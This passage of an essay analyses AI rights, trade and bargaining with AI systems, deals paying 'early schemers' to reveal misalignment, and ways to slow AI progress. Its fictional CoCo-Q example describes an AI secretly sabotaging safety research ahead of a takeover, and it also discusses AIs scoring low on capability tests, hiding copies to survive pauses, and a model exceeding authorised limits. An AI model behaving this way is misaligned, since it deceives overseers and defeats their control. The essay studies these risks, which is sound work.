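Even if trade is worth more than attacking, each side should attack if it expects the other to. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, it can accept a risk of up to 83%, but if trade is worth 5,001, a risk of 0.1% is too much. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant rights early, before AI is dangerous. Sharing the gains with weak systems would be a convincing sign of peaceful intentions, because people would be giving up what they could get by exploiting them.

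There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These are good reasons to take the proposal seriously, but the studies involved people, who can't copy themselves or double their strength in a few months as AI systems might.

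### When trade no longer protects people

Salib and Goldstein exclude from their argument AI so powerful that it could reliably defeat humanity and would need nothing from people. They write that giving such a system rights makes no difference because "we are dead either way". They think AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. Like Smith, they think comparative advantage could keep people useful unless AI is short of the energy people need. Selling land or minerals to AI would preserve peace only until people had sold them all.

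Trade could stop protecting people well before an AI became invulnerable or had no use for them. An AI attacks if it expects to gain more from attacking than from trading. Suppose trading with people would add 2% to what an AI could achieve, while by seizing their resources it would gain 10% but lose 3% in the fight. Attacking would leave it 7% ahead, so it would do better to attack than to trade. Mohseni found the same weakness in exchange generally.

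People could try to keep the peace through threats as well as trade, by making sure AIs would lose a lot if they attacked. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. AI depends on those chips more than ordinary life does.

### Living on property under AI law

People might not need to be useful if they owned enough property. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes a 2009 blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care mainly that the locals respect their property. Hanson thinks people should likewise care more about sharing laws with robots than sharing values. In a rich enough economy, people's "retirement income" could buy them a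 comfortable but not central place.

Humans would be protected because AI systems would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. If they let a court take a person's house, they might weaken the rule that protects their own data centres. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and AI, and similarly argues that superintelligent systems would stay in it partly because it would protect them from one another.

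But AI systems could respect one another's property and still take people's. The United States enforced contracts between its citizens throughout the nineteenth century while taking land it had promised to Native American nations by treaty. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business in Portugal, because they couldn't recover loans from people in prison. The confiscations harmed Portugal's trade, as Hanson's argument would suggest, but that didn't prevent them.

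People's rights would be even harder to enforce once the police, judges and soldiers were AI systems. People could insist on human judges, but they would still need AI police to carry out the judgments. The police might do so because they cared about the law, in which case people would be relying on AI's values after all. Or they might do so because they feared other AI systems, but that would help people only if those other systems were willing to defend human property. Hanson's argument is strongest if many AI systems need a shared legal system and can't easily exclude people from it.

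People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. Suppose they earn 5% a year on it, spend 4%, and lose 3% through bad bargains and legal disputes with much cleverer opponents. Their wealth would halve in about 34 years. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because children may agree to foolish ones, and people dealing with superintelligence might need the same protection.

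Even if the arrangement held, people would have comfort without much power, like the humans in Bales's example who live well on Earth while AI systems decide what happens everywhere else.

### Paying an AI to reveal its goals

*Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) proposes that people make smaller deals with AI systems before those systems are powerful enough to threaten them. An "early schemer" is a misaligned AI that secretly works against its developers but has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future.

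In their fictional example, a company in March 2028 uses such a system, called CoCo-Q, to automate software engineering. CoCo-Q quietly sabotages safety research but never tries to take over. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, a misaligned successor that can do all AI research, and the deployment eventually leads to a takeover. CoCo-Q gains nothing from the takeover unless CoCo-R shares its goals or chooses to reward it. The company might have prevented the takeover by paying CoCo-Q to reveal what it knew.

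Under such a deal, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report weaknesses in the company's security. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests and could make contracts for it. The AI could direct some of the money to a cause it cared about, or to computing power for working out what it wanted. Most of the money would stay in escrow until after the transition, when people would have better tools to check whether the AI had kept its word. Here people would ally with a weak AI against a stronger one, whereas Ngo worries about people and AI joining forces against everyone else.

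Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of getting everything it wants by itself, and thinks there is a 20% chance that people will be able and willing to keep a deal. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept any offer of more than 5% of everything. A stronger AI with a 50% chance of winning would refuse even an offer of everything, because it would expect to receive it only 20% of the time. An AI with modest goals might accept much less, however likely it is to win.

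Such a concession could leave people better off if the deal made them much safer. If the deal cut the chance of a later takeover from 30% to 20%, people could give away 6% of the future and still expect to keep about 75% of it, compared with 70% without the deal.

### Whether either side could trust the other

An AI has good reason to doubt that people would give it what they promised in a deal. By default it forgets a negotiation, while the company can keep a record and use the AI's admissions against it. Developers also control what the AI sees and often lie to it in tests. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that even a genuine offer could look like another test.

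In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden argues that humans should be able to make credible promises to help AI systems that help them. He proposes that companies publish policies explaining when they intend to be honest with AI. Companies could still test their systems. They could tell an AI that some of what it had seen on certain subjects was false, without saying which parts, and reserve their promise of honesty for negotiations. But the AI would have to believe the policy, and developers who can teach it false facts could have made up the policy too.

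Keeping promises would help. Redwood Research says people are building a good record in deals with AI, and recommends paying an AI immediately when it can show straight away that a deal has improved its behaviour. But no company can yet have a record of keeping promises that fall due only after the transition. Some promises would also be too large to keep. For example, no company could repay an AI for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world. The online discussion of *Being honest with AIs* includes a promise to compensate AI systems that act against their own interests to help people, but notes that the compensation would probably need a limit.

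People would have just as much reason to doubt the AI. They can check whether a security weakness is real, but not whether the AI will keep a promise never to attempt a takeover. An AI that agreed to a deal in one conversation might not know about it in the next, so Redwood Research suggests training it on documents that describe the deal. An AI might also claim to be misaligned when it isn't. If 10% of systems were schemers and all of them confessed, but 20% of the others confessed falsely, only about 36% of confessions would be true. Payment should therefore depend on evidence that the AI was scheming and could help, as Redwood Research recommends.

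*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For example, a company could give an AI computing power as soon as engineers confirmed a security weakness it had reported. Such deals are probably the most practical place to start, because neither side has to trust the other for long. But they can't secure an AI's good behaviour after it becomes strong enough to break its promises.

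### What people might owe AI systems

All these proposals treat AI rights as a way to protect people, and they would apply even to AI that felt nothing, as long as it responded to incentives. But if some AI systems have welfare that matters morally, people may owe them something even when those systems are harmless.

Nobody knows which AI systems would qualify. Salib and Goldstein report that some philosophers think consciousness is enough, while others also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain. On another view, it matters whether a being has goals that others can frustrate. Scientists also disagree about what makes something conscious. Some theories focus on how information moves through a mind, which a computer might imitate, and others on living brains or bodies. A mistake could lead people to exploit vast numbers of suffering systems, or to give up resources for systems that have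 no interests.

Salib and Goldstein think that even people who worry about AI suffering should argue for AI rights on safety grounds. People rarely make large sacrifices for other species, as factory farming shows, and they are more likely to grant rights that also benefit humans. The right to trade could also help an AI that has real interests, because it could choose what it wants instead of relying on people to guess.

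This is good political advice, but it leaves out part of the moral case. A weak system with nothing to sell would gain little from a right to make contracts, however much it could suffer. The safety argument also gives people no reason to respect AI systems' rights once doing so no longer makes people safer. Salib and Goldstein say that overriding rights granted for safety would matter less morally than overriding human rights, but that is true only if the AI's interests count for less than people's.

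People might owe AI systems protection without owing them power, just as they can ban cruelty to animals without giving animals a vote. An AI that could understand laws and keep agreements would have a stronger claim to a say in how society is run, and Carlsmith allows that sharing power with such systems might eventually be right. But it would be hard to decide how much of a say to give systems that can copy themselves. If the equivalent of 20 million AI workers grew tenfold a year and each counted as a person, they would outnumber humanity in less than three years. *Against Coercion* leaves open how to count copies.

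### Rights as a route to power

An AI with money and property could buy chips to make itself smarter, or weapons and political influence to make itself harder to resist. *Against Coercion* would give the AI inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing power it needs to exist. People would give up little if this only meant storing the weights safely. But if it meant providing enough computing power for the AI to pursue its goals, people could no longer lawfully withhold that computing power and would lose one of their best sources of leverage.

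Salib and Goldstein propose a narrower set of rights. AI systems would have no right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Laws could forbid them from buying weapons or political influence and require them to report how they use computing power. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how much power the AI could gain from it. They argue that these duties would work only if AI systems also had rights, because an AI must own something before a penalty can take it away.

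They also argue that rights are more likely to reduce risk than to increase it. In their model, moderately powerful AI without rights is practically certain to fight, so rights can at worst delay the conflict and let the AI grow stronger first. This conclusion depends heavily on that certainty. Suppose people would lose half of all early conflicts, and granting rights would lead to a 40% chance of a later AI takeover. Rights would then reduce the chance of defeat from 50% to 40% if conflict without them is certain, but raise it from 25% to 40% if that conflict is only 50% likely.

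Some experts fear that legal rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and that courts have long experience of balancing them. It adds that advanced AI might be less willing to cooperate with people who could delete it whenever they liked. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it.

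The law could let people pause an AI immediately and hold a hearing afterwards, much as the police can arrest a suspect before a trial. This is a good answer to the fear that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to shut them down. If the AI had hidden copies elsewhere, neither this rule nor denying it rights would help.

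## Slowing the transition and fixing terms in advance

While people still control the chips, the companies and the law, they could use that control to slow AI progress, so that the period of rough parity between humans and AI lasts longer. Pausing one AI system would not be enough, because companies could still build a stronger one. People could also settle now how to divide power later, before anyone knows who will be strongest.

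### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, the winner will control everything, and one of them has a 20% chance of winning. That country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources. It would get the same amount on average, but most people value the first fifth of the world's resources far more than the last fifth.

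A simple way to express these diminishing returns is to value a share at its square root. A sure 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. The weaker country would gain from any guaranteed share above 4%, because √0.04 = 0.2. Its rival, with an 80% chance of winning, would need more than 64%, because √0.64 = 0.8. Any deal that gave the weaker country between 4% and 36% would therefore be better for both countries than racing.

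| Weaker side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most the stronger side would give |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (evenly matched) | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 0% | nothing | nothing |

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the incentive to share disappears once there is a winner. On these figures, most of that incentive has disappeared long before then, since a country that is 95% sure of winning would give up only about a tenth of the resources. Overconfidence can also prevent an agreement, because no division can satisfy both sides if each thinks it has more than about a 71% chance of winning.

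The argument is weaker for rulers who value resources in proportion to their amount, because the gamble is worth as much to them as the guarantee. It fails for a ruler who wants supremacy for its own sake. But AI could also take over during the race and leave both countries with nothing. If the chance of that were one in ten, a country's 20% chance of winning would fall to 18%. Even a ruler who didn't mind risk would then prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources, provided the agreement prevented a takeover.

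### Holding the winner to its word

This is another commitment problem, because once the race is over the loser can't make the winner hand over what it promised. An unreliable promise may still be worth having if nobody has to give anything up for it, but most useful agreements would require somebody to do so first.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading power could keep its lead by agreement if it credibly promised to share power and benefits with the countries behind it. A comfortable lead would let it slow down during the most dangerous period. Suppose a country gives up a 20% chance of winning everything in return for a promised 20% share, and values any share by the square root of its size. It gains from the deal only if it thinks the winner is more than about 45% likely to keep the promise. If the promised share is only 10%, that threshold rises to about 63%.

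MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making such commitments credible would be very challenging, but suggest that AI could help. They also think countries could make treaties more easily if each could verify how the other's AI systems would behave. A country might train its systems to honour the agreement and let its rival check them. A winner that wanted to break the agreement would first have to retrain its AI. This arrangement would require reliable alignment and a way to inspect a rival's most secret systems, and countries don't have either yet.

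An agreement to share power would require less trust if part of it were carried out in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries to prevent any one group from gaining too much power. Those countries would then already hold something that the winner of the race to superintelligence needed, so they wouldn't have to rely on its gratitude. This protection would last until the winner could make its own chips.

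### Rules within a country, and resources nobody owns

The same reasoning applies to groups within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Suppose a hundred groups each have a 1% chance of doing so, and each values power at the square root of its share. An equal share is then worth √0.01 = 0.1 to each group, ten times the 0.01 that a 1% chance of complete control is worth, so all hundred should support a rule against seizing power. But a group that came to think its chance was above 10% would do better to oppose the rule, and it might by then have the money and influence to block it.

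Some of the people who could insist on such rules will also lose their leverage. Machine learning researchers could form what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would lose most of that influence once AI did their jobs.

People might also fail to act because each advance looks too small to justify acting. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half of the labour of machine learning researchers. Such a rule is easier to accept before the trigger is reached, because nobody has to give up anything yet. This trigger may not be far off. By Anthropic's own count, AI already does about a quarter of its research with only high-level supervision, although that isn't quite the same measure.

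Agreements about outer space are promising for the same reason, since nobody owns the resources beyond Earth or knows who will be able to reach them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring United Nations approval for claims on those resources and a high degree of international consensus for missions beyond the Solar System. The rules could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. The last major space treaty has been in force for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make important new agreements by about 2027. Such a treaty could give people some say over the places that AI systems take for themselves in Bales's example, but only if whoever launched the missions obeyed human law.

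### Whether AI systems could be parties

An AI system with the same square-root values and a 1% chance of taking over should accept a guaranteed 0.01% of everything instead, so people would have to give up very little. But an AI might value resources in proportion to their amount. It would then place no extra value on certainty, and people would have to offer at least 1%.

People also can't yet make the most important agreement, because the other party, a future superintelligence, doesn't exist. By the time it does, it may already know that it is the stronger party, and the argument works only if each party faces a real chance of ending up weak. Today's AI systems do face an uncertain future, because companies replace them, but they can't bind their successors.

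People can still make commitments of their own, for example by granting AI systems some legal rights early. This could improve relations with AI systems that remember it and care about it, but it gives little assurance about a superintelligence that does neither. How such a system is trained matters more than any agreement with it. Settling terms in advance is therefore mainly a way for people to share power with one another. That would also give fewer people a reason to seek an AI ally against the rest.

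### What slowing down would change

Whether slowing AI progress lengthens the period of rough parity depends on how and when the slowdown happens. Suppose AI will be half as strong as humans in a year, and its relative strength doubles every four months.

| Measure | When AI reaches half of human strength | Time from half to twice human strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months |
| Six-month pause before then | 18 months | 8 months |
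| Six-month pause during parity | 12 months | 14 months |
| Half speed throughout | 24 months | 16 months |

An early pause gives people time to prepare, but it doesn't extend the time they have to bargain with AI once the two sides are evenly matched. It could even shorten that time. If companies kept buying chips during a one-year pause, they would end it with far more computing power and might quickly make up some of the lost progress.

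Slower progress also makes each round of bargaining less dangerous. Suppose each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of their combined strength. If AI's relative strength doubles every month, humans' chance falls from 50% to 33% in the month after parity. If it doubles every six months, their chance falls to about 47% in that month. A three-point loss is much easier to compensate for than a 17-point one, so humans would have less reason to stop bargaining and fight.

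People disagree about when to slow down. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used training method and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, addressed this in three lectures in November. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

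MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the opposite option, speeding up algorithmic progress now. This would use up some of the possible improvements before the explosion began and slow its fastest stage. If software could improve a thousandfold before reaching its limits, a tenfold gain now would leave only a hundredfold for later. This makes sense if AI does little of the research in the meantime. With AI already doing much of it, deliberate acceleration might start the explosion it was supposed to soften, so Christiano's order seems safer.

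### The proposals of September 2026

The least intrusive of Chan and colleagues' September 2026 proposals is for AI companies to report standard figures to governments and outside auditors. The figures would cover how much of a company's research is done by AI, how fast algorithms are improving, and how the company divides its research spending. Companies would also report incidents, where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, and how they supervise it. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which figures to report.

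Reporting wouldn't slow the shift in power, but it would let people know the shift had begun while they could still respond. AI companies know a good deal that outsiders don't. According to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused real harm. Reports would have to be frequent, because if AI's strength doubled every month, a three-month-old report would describe systems an eighth as strong as the current ones.

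Embedded auditors could work faster because they would already be inside the company. Chan and colleagues compare them to the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Governments could also require an independent evaluation before a company uses a new system internally, since the research loop would start to benefit from the system at that point. Auditors would make it harder to start a secret intelligence explosion or build a secretly loyal AI, but they would need the authority to stop what they find as well as report it.

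One way to slow the transition directly is to limit how much AI capabilities can rise in a given period, as Chan and colleagues suggest. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also mentions compulsory pauses at set levels of capability and bans on some ways of using AI to improve AI. Any such limit needs a trustworthy measure of capability, and companies and their AI systems would both have a motive to score low. A good limit would also have to count the computing power used for research, because otherwise a company could keep its AI at the same level and run a hundred times as many copies.

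The option to pause particular experiments would preserve people's leverage without slowing anything by default. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of the data centres where AI does AI research, and procedures agreed with their operators for stopping specific workloads. A threat to stop one experiment is more believable than a threat to shut down every data centre, because shutting them all down would also cut off hospitals. The paper also suggests running some of this research on networks with no outside connection, because an AI system that had copied itself elsewhere could survive a pause.

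Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools before they need them, so that countries could agree to slow down without fearing that others will cheat and pull ahead. Meanwhile, countries could share information about incidents, say clearly what they would do to deter a rival's intelligence explosion, and rehearse such an explosion in war games. Verification would make states' promises to each other more credible, but not promises made by an AI system.

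People can also gain time by responding faster. The paper recommends making emergency plans and finding safe ways for governments to use AI in policymaking. If a government could decide in one month what now takes two, it could make as many decisions in an eight-month period of parity as it now makes in 16 months.

The paper asks policymakers to consider these measures but doesn't set the speed limit or the capability thresholds. It argues that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to settle such details beforehand. Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, but they did so in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*, so it doesn't commit either company to anything.

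### What companies and governments have done

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, adding that progress "will still seem fast". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he was reacting to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spend it on alignment.

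Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and finally governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can only observe the pace of progress, so limiting it would require rival companies to coordinate. Amodei says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

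Elon Musk also endorsed the call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse, but it wouldn't lengthen the period of rough parity, because companies would still use their best systems for research. It could also widen the gap between the few people with access and everyone else, which is one of the conditions for a coup.

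OpenAI has stopped some of its work. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week August pause in the training that prepares models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to Stan, the company also paused training of its most capable models in late September. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

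These decisions are good evidence that a leading company will accept some commercial loss for safety. They are weaker evidence that it will slow the research loop. OpenAI's researchers used much more AI in October than in September, so AI's part in the research seems to have kept growing despite the pause. OpenAI also set the timing of the pause itself and can end it when it chooses.

Governments have been less willing to slow down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*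 (Associated Press, 2026). Those measures could make it harder for executives to misuse AI, but they don't by themselves limit how fast AI improves.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China also announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with a further exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the incident sharing that Chan and colleagues recommend, and could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The two governments are still far from an agreement on pace or on sharing the gains.

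In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, along with steps Anthropic would take voluntarily. Amodei argues that the likelihood of the danger depends on how companies build AI, including whether they are willing or legally required to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

### If only one side slows down

If a country with a six-month lead stops for a year while its rival carries on, it ends up six months behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that safety regulation would probably need international agreement, because otherwise it could favour the countries that ignored it. The objection also applies to companies, and is strongest where competitors are close together.

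To protect the American lead in AI, Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better security against model theft. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the West would keep its advantage even if American progress slowed. If so, the United States could slow down without a treaty and stay ahead, as long as the delay was shorter than its lead.

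But measures that protect a lead can make an agreement harder to reach. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. A country that expects chip controls to keep it permanently behind has little reason to believe the leader will share later. An explicit offer of a guaranteed share might change that, especially if it came while China still had a serious chance of winning.

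Checking compliance is another obstacle. In Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei acknowledges that it would be hard to verify what authoritarian states were doing. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND recommends that the United States build the means of verification before deciding whether to use it, as part of a strategy of keeping its options open. But the strategy also aims to secure an American advantage, so a rival might distrust the country's reasons for keeping those options open.

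### Who would hold the brake

Anyone who can pause AI research can also decide whose research to pause. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. A government with that power over all large data centres would be well placed to make a private deal with the company it spared, or with that company's AI. A limit on the pace of research that applied to every company could also help the leading companies by making them harder to overtake.

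One way to reduce this danger would be to separate the power to pause experiments from the power to exempt companies from the rules. Any one of several independent bodies could pause an experiment for a few days, while all of them would have to agree to exempt a company. A body could still misuse short pauses to harass a company, but that is less dangerous than a secret exemption. International control would need a similar division, or the country that ran the inspections could use them to win the race.

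### What delay costs

Slower progress would also delay cures and other benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei still wants slower progress. A person who dies because a cure was delayed loses everything, even if the delay is short compared with the history of civilisation.

About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Even if AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. That threshold is low if Christiano's estimate is anywhere near right, but a delay that companies didn't use to make AI safer might not reach it. This rough calculation includes only people alive today and counts no loss from a takeover that left people alive but powerless.

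Slowing the development of stronger models would delay their benefits, but companies could offset part of that loss by letting people make full use of existing models. Hospitals and laboratories take years to adopt new tools, so many of the benefits of existing AI are still to come. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that societies tend to invest more in safety as they get richer. Wealth from today's AI could therefore make people more willing to wait for stronger models.
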